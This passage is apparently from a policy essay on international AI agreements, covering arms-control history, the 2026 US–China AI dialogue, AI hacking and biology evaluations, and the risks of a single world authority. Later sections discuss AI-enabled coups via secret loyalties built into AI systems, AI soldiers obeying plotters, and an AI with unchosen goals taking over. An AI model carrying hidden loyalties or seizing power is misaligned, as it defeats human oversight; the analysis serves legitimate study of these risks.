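The inspectors are equally good in every row, so faster AI progress could ruin an agreement that had worked well, even if no one became better at hiding violations. The other states must also be willing to act. If a state considering cheating has a 12-month breakout time and expects the others to punish only 60% of the violations they discover in time, its chance of punishment falls from 65% to 39%, and even the harsher penalty no longer deters it.

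### The arms-control record

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992. The convention let states complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

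Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, but they missed a serious violation: Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium elsewhere, sometimes in other buildings at the same complex. The agency discovered the full programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. In 2003, the United States invaded Iraq, claiming that it had revived its weapons programmes, but found no active nuclear programme.

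Inspectors found early evidence that North Korea was hiding plutonium, but other states failed to stop it from building a bomb. The inspectors began work in 1992, and within months their samples indicated that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The United States considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed to freeze the plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested its first bomb in October 2006. Other states had 14 years to act after the discovery, so they failed because they had no penalty that was both severe enough and safe enough to use, rather than because the breakout time was short.

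The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much better record. By July 2023, inspectors had verified that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. Investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017, and in 2021 the other members suspended its right to vote. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

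Low temptation probably explains much of this success, since most large armies had come to regard chemical weapons as not very useful. If undetected cheating is worth 65 instead of 100, and being caught is worth 0, a detection rate of about 8% is enough to deter cheating.

The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow come closest to an agreement between equals. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, compared with around 12,000 at the height of the Cold War, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). The two countries inspected each other's bases and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about weapons movements. Each had reason to comply because the other could respond in kind, and because a few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side destroy the other's missile submarines.

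The New START treaty had weakened before it expired. Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, while promising to observe the main limits, according to *End of Russia-US nuclear accords* by the Russian state agency TASS. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021. President Vladimir Putin proposed that both countries keep to the limits for one more year, but President Donald Trump never formally replied, Reuters reports in *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*.

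New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Trump called it a bad deal that Russia was violating, and said he wanted a better one. He also wanted to include China, which refused because it had an estimated 600 warheads while the United States and Russia had about 4,000 each. Experts told Reuters that within a couple of years the United States and Russia could each deploy hundreds of warheads above the treaty's limit.

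*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had declined to hold talks under current conditions (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear arms together for the first time on 19 November, but agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

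An agreement meant to provide lasting security has to survive changes of government, quarrels over unrelated wars and its expiry date. If it has a 4% chance of ending each year, it has about an even chance of ending within 17 years. The end of New START did not bring immediate disaster, since neither side could quickly turn the lapse into a decisive advantage. If an AI agreement lapsed when breakout time was only a few months, the parties might have no time to negotiate another.

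### Which cases resemble AI

| Case | How AI is similar | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Forbidden work can look like legitimate research | Frontier AI still needs large data centres |
| Iraq | A state can declare some sites and hide others | No coalition could safely force inspectors on the United States or China |
| North Korea | Punishing a violation could start a war | A first bomb brought security, not world domination |
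| Chemical weapons | Inspectors have to work inside private industry | Governments value AI far more |
| New START | The main parties are nuclear powers that can't overrule each other | Small violations gave no decisive advantage, and warheads are easier to count |

For now, an AI agreement between the United States and China would resemble New START in its parties and the North Korean case in how hard it would be to punish a violator. If training methods keep improving until dangerous systems need little compute, detecting violations will become more like searching for secret biological laboratories. Violations would then be hard to both detect and punish, which is the worst combination in the historical record.

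None of these agreements required a great power to give up an advantage that might end its rivalry with the others for good. The Baruch Plan came closer, since it would have required the United States to give up its atomic monopoly, but it never took effect. The record therefore shows that equals can keep agreements when the temptation to cheat is moderate, as it was under New START, but not that they would keep them if they thought a successful violation would make them dominant forever.

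War on the Rocks (2026) identifies two more obstacles. AI has so many civilian and military uses that governments would be reluctant to reveal what they can do with it. They also don't know how large AI's military advantages will be, which makes them unwilling to accept any limit. Uncertainty could also make states more willing to accept limits, because a state that doesn't know whether it will win a race has more to gain from stopping it. But this motive is weaker for a state that thinks it is ahead.

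### Deudney's mutual restraints

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that there is a middle form, which he calls "negarchy", between anarchy, in which nobody stands above the parties, and hierarchy, in which somebody rules them. Members of a negarchy restrain one another so that none can attack the rest and no centre can dominate them all. He also argues that people need protection from both their neighbours and their rulers, and that anarchy becomes more dangerous as weapons grow more destructive and reach farther.

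Deudney's main example is the early United States. The constitution that took effect in 1789 barred the states from making treaties. They needed Congress's consent to keep troops in peacetime, or to go to war unless they were invaded. But they kept their militias, and the federal army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. The president, Congress and the courts also restrained one another. The states were therefore more tightly bound than allies are, but the central government was far from having a monopoly of force.

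The Civil War is the obvious objection. Eleven states left the union in 1860 and 1861, and at least 620,000 people died in the war that followed. The restraints had contained many lesser disputes, including South Carolina's refusal to collect federal tariffs in the 1830s, but they failed over slavery. For decades, politicians had tried to keep a balance between slave and free states. By 1860, Southern leaders feared that they would soon be a permanent minority, unable to protect slavery, and they chose to leave while they still thought they could win. The North then restored the union by conquest, and the central government became much stronger.

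Defenders of the middle form can reply that the system kept the peace among the states for 72 years, and that slavery was an injustice the constitution had protected from the start. A union without that flaw might have lasted. But AI could create the same fear of permanently losing power between rival countries. The American states also shared a language and courts, which the United States and China do not.

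Mutual restraints would still have a practical advantage over a treaty that relies on punishment after the fact. If two countries' inspectors must both approve a large training run, or chips stop working when other members withhold permission, the response is already in place when somebody cheats. In the example with a six-month breakout time, removing the two-month delay raises the chance of detecting cheating in time from 34% to 47%. That is enough to deter a cheater who would get 0 if caught, but not one who would still get 50. It would be difficult to persuade each power to accept such restraints before it needs them, and to make sure it can't quietly remove them later.

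### The US–China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less. Their first official talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. People who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. That November, in Peru, both governments agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

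Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a new dialogue (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). At their Washington summit in September, they formally established it and promised a further exchange in November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (AFP, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

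The dialogue and the channel don't limit what anyone may build, and neither includes verification or enforcement. War on the Rocks therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. They are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement.

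An incident channel could still prevent a war if an AI system attacked a foreign network without its own government's knowledge. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Two days before Trump and Xi met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

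Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ reported that nobody had said what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

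A rule about human involvement would be very hard to verify. Outside observers can't tell a strike that an officer approved from one that a machine ordered, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds meets the wording of the rule but exercises little control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide what counts as a major military action and how much human participation is enough.

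The two governments also continue to compete. A new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Trump said afterwards, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). A government that believes this expects AI to settle the competition for good, which gives it the strongest temptation to cheat on an agreement.

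Chinese leaders may not see AI as a single race to a decisive breakthrough. Scott Kennedy, an expert on China's economy, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races", mostly to apply AI in industry. If he is right, China has less reason to break an agreement, but also less reason to want one. Some Americans suspect that China's emphasis on applications hides a secret programme, and only verification could reassure them.

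Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that current relations allow, VOA reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. Washington and Moscow did not sign their first strategic arms agreements until 1972, nine years after they set up the Cold War hotline. On the same schedule, limits on AI would arrive in 2035. If training efficiency tripled every year until then, a given capability would need about 20,000 times less compute than it does today.

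## Does attack or defence gain more as AI advances?

Rival powers could accept weaker agreements if their defences could withstand whatever a cheater built. AI helps both attackers and defenders, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's models the advantage can shift between them as both invest more. Researchers have measured fairly well which computer systems AI can break into. They know much less about how quickly people repair the weaknesses it finds, and even less about whether AI favours attack or defence in biology.

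### What AI can break into

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates how long various hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted.

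The trend before April doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But AISI is running out of hard tasks. Its longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The tasks are also self-contained puzzles in which nobody is trying to stop the attacker.

To get closer to real attacks, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10. But the network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

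AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder range with strong security and no planted weakness. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which puts its success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

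Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects login credentials. No security team was watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services they should have had to break into first, though they still had no passwords.

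The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable description of the models' abilities, since they might do better with bigger budgets or a human guide. But the findings don't set a minimum for what the models could do on real networks, where a good security team might catch an intruder that took 15 hours. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade such a team. But many real companies are less secure than the simulated one, and he thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some of them without human help.

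OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found a way to take over a computer when a hardened browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

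OpenAI was assessing its own product, but AISI said that the Zero Energy results support the classification. The classification covers only the ability to attack, but defenders can use the same ability to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Some defenders have already used AI to find large numbers of vulnerabilities. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in a version of its Firefox browser, after an earlier model had found 22 in a slightly older version. Its chief technology officer wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*). British pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

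Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so these numbers can't show that defenders are close to winning. A more informative test is whether a stronger model finds fewer flaws in the same code. Firefox did badly on that test in early 2026, when the stronger model found 12 times as many flaws as its predecessor. During OpenAI's tests, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, one of the most closely examined programs in the world.

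After a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm that it is real and write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it.

Public data on these later steps come mainly from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects early access to Mythos Preview. By early November 2026, Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked 217 (about 0.6%) as fixed. The list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings since September, with only 15 more fixes, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about software vulnerabilities.

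But the 0.6% figure makes patching look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Most of the listed findings had also not reached anyone who could fix them. By September, Anthropic had reported only about 2,100 of the 26,153 to the software's maintainers, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even so, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of the flaws they knew about.

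Of 23 critical open-source projects in one survey, 11 had only one or two maintainers (Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*). The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August 2026 it was getting roughly 70 (Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). A team that can handle 30 reports a month would easily keep up with nine, but if 70 arrived each month, its backlog would reach 480 after a year. Some reports will be mistaken. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner.

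More money would help defenders repair software flaws. IBM and Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind an effort that has repaired more than 400 flaws in Java software since June (Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*). AI can also write repairs, though a person may still need to check that they don't break something else.

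Installing patches is the part that AI has changed least. The NCSC now tells organizations to patch within hours, not days. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days after a patch became available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. About 8% were still open after a year.

Many attacks don't depend on new software flaws, and even flawless software won't stop an employee from giving away a password. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88% of incidents at large organizations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

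So far, the damage has not risen as much as the models' abilities. The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant cyber incidents in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before, which is some evidence that attackers have not yet gained a large advantage. But the period ended before OpenAI released Astra, and victims don't report every attack. In November the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, because AI can find long-neglected weaknesses on a huge scale (The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*).

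### The defenders' head start

For now, the companies that own the strongest models can decide who uses them. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, and planned to extend access to other defenders. Companies lose that control once an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, is equally capable. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

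The research institute Epoch estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in general capability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months for hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, was about as good on short hacking tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, and about as good on cyber ranges as one from seven months earlier. A long attempt at a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with a closed model.

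OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, so on this estimate an open model should match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects this in 2027. It could take longer, because AISI measured the gap before any open model had matched the large jump of April 2026. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was still significantly below the frontier. But its safeguards did nothing to prevent offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

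Defenders may also have less time than the gap suggests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5, which appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, equalled it on a range of cyber benchmarks. A company that restricts its model therefore gives defenders a long lead only if its competitors are equally careful.

Suppose it takes 60 days to confirm a flaw and 30 to write and release a repair (both figures are invented). A lead of four months, or about 120 days, would then leave users 30 days to install the repair before attackers get an open model that can find the same flaw. At the pace Verizon measured, well over half of the vulnerable systems would still be exposed by then. A lead of seven months would give users about 120 days, and most systems would be safe, but not those slowest to be updated. Early access is therefore much more useful if the people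 who confirm and repair flaws also get help.

The contest between attackers and defenders also starts again with each stronger model. The defenders' position will improve over time only if each generation of models finds fewer flaws in important code than the last.

### Biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work is a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. On the main measure, completing the core steps, 5.2% of the AI group (4 of 77) succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (5 of 76).

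The trial counts against the idea that models of that time could turn almost anyone into a virologist, but it can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. If AI had really doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6.

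AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more worrying. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result doesn't contradict the trial, because a person can have a good plan and still contaminate the samples.

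Developers have been more cautious than the trial alone would justify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a product in July. Both decisions rested on judgements about what might be possible rather than on measurements of what novices could do in a laboratory. But the models in the trial are now more than a year old. In hacking, less than a year separated models that could not finish a weakly defended range from one that beat a hardened range every time. Models' help with laboratory work may not improve as quickly, because much of the difficulty is manual, but a null result from 2025 is weak evidence about how much models could help novices in 2027.

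Defence is slower against pandemics than against cyberattacks. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. No country authorized a fully tested vaccine until Britain did in December, and by the end of 2021 about half of the world's people had received a full course. AI could speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution took most of the time. Governments and vaccine researchers aim to get from sequence to vaccine in 100 days, but an outbreak that started with 100 people and doubled every three days could in principle reach everyone on Earth in about 80.

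Earlier detection would be of limited help. Suppose sewage monitoring in a city detects a new virus once 5,000 people have it, which would take about 17 days in the same outbreak. A system ten times as sensitive would detect it at 500 cases, only ten days sooner. Much routine monitoring would miss it entirely because it tests for known viruses.

Cleaning the air avoids that problem, and there is some evidence that it works. In an experiment at a hospital in Lima, published in 2009, researchers piped air from a ward of tuberculosis patients to guinea pigs. Untreated air infected 35% of the animals, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. That is close to the fourfold reduction Buterin suggests for better air. However, the test involved one disease in one ward, and people also infect one another at home and in close conversation. Few buildings have such lamps, and installing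 them depends much more on money and construction than on progress in AI.

### Different answers in different domains

In cybersecurity, attackers will probably gain more over the next year or two. The newest models can already break into a hardened network, open models that can do the same may be only months away, and many organizations still take weeks to patch their software. Defenders have better long-term prospects because they can use the strongest models first, on their own code, and can copy each repair to every computer that runs the program.

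Defenders in biology lack programmers' ability to remove a flaw before anyone attacks it. Doctors can't vaccinate people against a virus nobody has made yet, and each dose has to reach a separate person. A head start of four to seven months would therefore help little with vaccines, though it could help with air filters, masks and monitoring. AISI's estimate of the gap applies only to hacking, so the head start in biology might be longer or shorter. Biological attackers also need physical skill and materials, which is the main reason to think AI has not yet given them a large advantage.

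Even perfect cyber defence would barely reduce this danger. It would help protect AI models and dangerous genetic data from theft, but it would not stop someone who already had both.

Several measurements could change this picture.

| Measurement | Result that would favour defence | Result that would favour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Successive AI models search the same important code | Each finds fewer serious flaws | Each finds as many or more |
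| AI attackers face active defenders who also have AI | Defenders stop most attacks at similar cost | Attackers still succeed cheaply |
| Time from finding a flaw to installing the patch | Much shorter than the lag of open models | Longer than that lag |
| Novices attempt laboratory work with current models | They do no better than with the internet | They succeed several times as often |
| Ordinary buildings install air disinfection | Infections fall several-fold | Infections hardly fall |

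AISI has said it will add active defences to its ranges, which should help with the second of these. The laboratory trial would be harder to improve. It would need about 630 participants, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. The models might also be out of date before the results appeared.

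## Can a single authority be kept from becoming the catastrophe?

If defences against engineered viruses and AI that hacks lag behind these threats for years, an authority able to stop dangerous projects everywhere becomes more attractive. But an authority that powerful could also create a permanent tyranny, one of the four disasters on Barnett and Scher's list, and nobody outside the authority could reverse it.

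### What a singleton takes away

When a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization does too. Bostrom lists several forces that limit the damage when a single state fails: rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, its people may leave, foreign inventions may reach it, and the example of more successful societies may inspire reform. None of these would work against a bad singleton.

Outsiders have often limited the harm a government does to its own people. About three million people left East Germany for the West before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. In January 1979, Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. Outsiders can also correct sincere mistakes. Stalin's government backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and in 1948 it suppressed the subject. Biologists abroad kept working on genetics, so Soviet scientists could learn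 from them when they returned to it in the 1960s. If a single world authority had adopted Lysenko's theory, Soviet scientists might have had nobody to learn from.

A tyrant could capture a singleton, or its rulers could sincerely believe in a mistaken ideology and forbid the experiments that would expose the mistake. If an AI ruled, its makers might have given it the wrong goals. A singleton could also decay slowly. Bostrom notes that a world government would be further from ordinary people than national governments are, and so perhaps more prone to bureaucratic sclerosis. Such decay is easy to overlook, but it could ruin the protection that justified the authority. If the yearly chance that inspectors missed a catastrophic AI project started at 0.01% and grew by 5% a year, it would reach 1% in about 95 years.

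The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet", and that voter ignorance would be an even bigger problem than in national democracies. These are strong objections to a government that runs everything, but weaker ones to an authority that only polices AI, because people could still leave a badly run country for a better one.

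### What ended past tyrannies

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not last. Hitler's ended in military defeat. Stalin and Mao died in power, and their successors were less committed to their methods. *Stable totalitarianism* also lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of collapse. Although they did not last, totalitarian regimes killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century.

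Caplan thinks a totalitarian state lasts only if it finds successors who believe in it. In extracts from a draft on Econlib (2005), he argues that to keep up with freer rivals, the regime has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, which may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no freer rivals, so it would not have to take that risk. He therefore considers movement towards world government the great political danger.

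AI could solve the succession problem more directly. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to record a set of values exactly and build institutions that pursued them competently for millions of years. A dictator could leave power to an AI that shared his goals and never aged. He could also protect those goals from gradual change by keeping several copies and repairing them by majority vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of corruption in a year, the chance of a majority being corrupted in the same year would be about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and less than 1 in 2 billion with eleven. Eubanks recommends the same method for keeping data forever.

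Rulers have also been vulnerable to defection, because they need soldiers and police who obey. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. But the coup collapsed within three days. Elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, whereas AI soldiers loyal to the plotters would have.

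Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this worry in a 2025 report, which *AI-enabled coups* summarizes. They identify three things that would make a coup easier: AI workers and soldiers loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that developers build into AI systems, and exclusive access to the best AI. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* highlights another route from the report, in which a group with very strong hacking abilities disables or takes over enough autonomous weapons at once to decide a constitutional crisis.

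A singleton would face no outside pressure, whatever its technology, because no outside powers would exist. Economic failure might not bring the regime down either. Davidson suggests that a dictator could keep markets and leave most economic decisions dispersed, while AI systems loyal to him made the important political decisions. The dictatorship would then have much of the efficiency of a free society without the freedom, though Davidson says he has not thought this through.

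All this assumes that the ruler can align AI with his own wishes. If he fails, an AI with goals nobody chose may replace him. Progress in alignment therefore makes rule by such an AI less likely, but it also makes a lasting human tyranny more feasible.

The evidence for lock-in is also thinner than its importance would suggest. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* admits that its author's account of societies that stay stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later gave a much fuller argument, but it shows only that lock-in is technically feasible, not that anyone is likely to achieve it.

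### Guesses at the probability

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand (Econlib (2008)). In the chapter, he put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one. He warned that people who call for the world to unite against threats should consider that unification may be the greater threat.

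These are one economist's guesses, made before modern AI. The 250-fold difference between his estimates for a world of many countries and a world of one reflects how much he thinks free rivals weaken tyranny. If AI solved the succession problem, rivals would matter less, so his 0.1% estimate for many countries should rise considerably.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarians could capture institutions built to monitor and enforce rules against other global risks. It doesn't consider lasting totalitarianism particularly likely, because the regime would have to overcome serious technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. A single world authority, however, would no longer face resistance from outside.

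In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson estimates the chance of a narrower event, an AI-enabled coup in the United States, at 10%. He calls this figure "very made up" and says it is about the same as his figure for a takeover by AI itself. He thinks it likely that very few companies will develop superintelligence, that their chief executives will face few effective checks, and that they will want more influence. He is less sure that an executive would do something as extreme as building a secret loyalty into the AI, or that it would work. Giving each of those two steps a 40% chance yields 16%, which he considers roughly the same range as 10%. He says the figure should perhaps be higher because a head of government could also seize power.

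The technical step could well fail. Davidson expects armies to use hundreds of specialized AI systems, so a company's general model would have to build its loyalty into all of them without military reviewers noticing.

Davidson thinks China and Russia run a larger risk of a coup than the United States, because their leaders already hold much of the power they would need. But a coup in the United States may matter more to the rest of the world. *AI-enabled coups* suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to seize the country that leads in AI and expand from there. Davidson doubts that the United States would try to dominate everyone if power within it stayed divided. He points out that many influential Americans value trade and democracy and that American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, though a dictator could overrule them all.

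A multipolar order could also lead to world tyranny, and that tyranny would have none of the safeguards that the founders of a planned singleton might include.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the fear of runaway AI, unlike the fear of concentrated power, rests largely on thought experiments. But every past tyranny had foreign rivals and human guards, so the fear of a permanent tyranny also goes beyond the historical record.

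### Safeguards and the people with the guns

A safeguard against tyranny has to work even when leaders decide to break the rules and their guards obey them. Several popular safeguards, used alone, fail in that case.

A narrow mandate, which is all that Bostrom's argument supports, would leave schools, taxes and most laws to national governments. This would restrain officials who respect the law, but others could misuse the authority's tools, because tools that can search every laboratory and data centre can usually find dissidents too. The Netherlands kept a detailed population register for ordinary administration, and after 1940 the German occupiers used it to find Jews. They murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the country.

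Limits built into an authority's tools are stronger than limits written into its mandate. In Cankaya's verification scheme, the inspectors' equipment sends back only hashes, so nobody could use it to read private messages. A would-be tyrant would first have to replace the equipment, which takes time and might alert people. Bostrom concedes that even a well-intentioned surveillance system creates some risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", but adds that building one carefully in calm times might lower the overall risk if the alternative is a worse system built in a panic.

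Bostrom suggests making such a system depend on several parties' permission. Requiring more of them to agree makes the system harder for a tyrant to seize, but also more likely to fail in an emergency. Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and a would-be tyrant has an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each. His chance of getting enough keys is about 0.9% if the system requires three and 0.05% if it requires four. But suppose each honest body also has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing in a real emergency. The chance that the system fails is then about 0.9% if it requires three keys and 8% if it requires four.

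If one president appoints all five keyholders, whoever captures the presidency gets every key. The three Soviet briefcases did not provide the protection of separate keyholders in 1991, because the plotters were able to collect them all. Guards can also seize the machinery and change the locks. Keys therefore help only if replacing them takes longer than the rest of society needs to respond, so the breakout problem recurs inside the authority.

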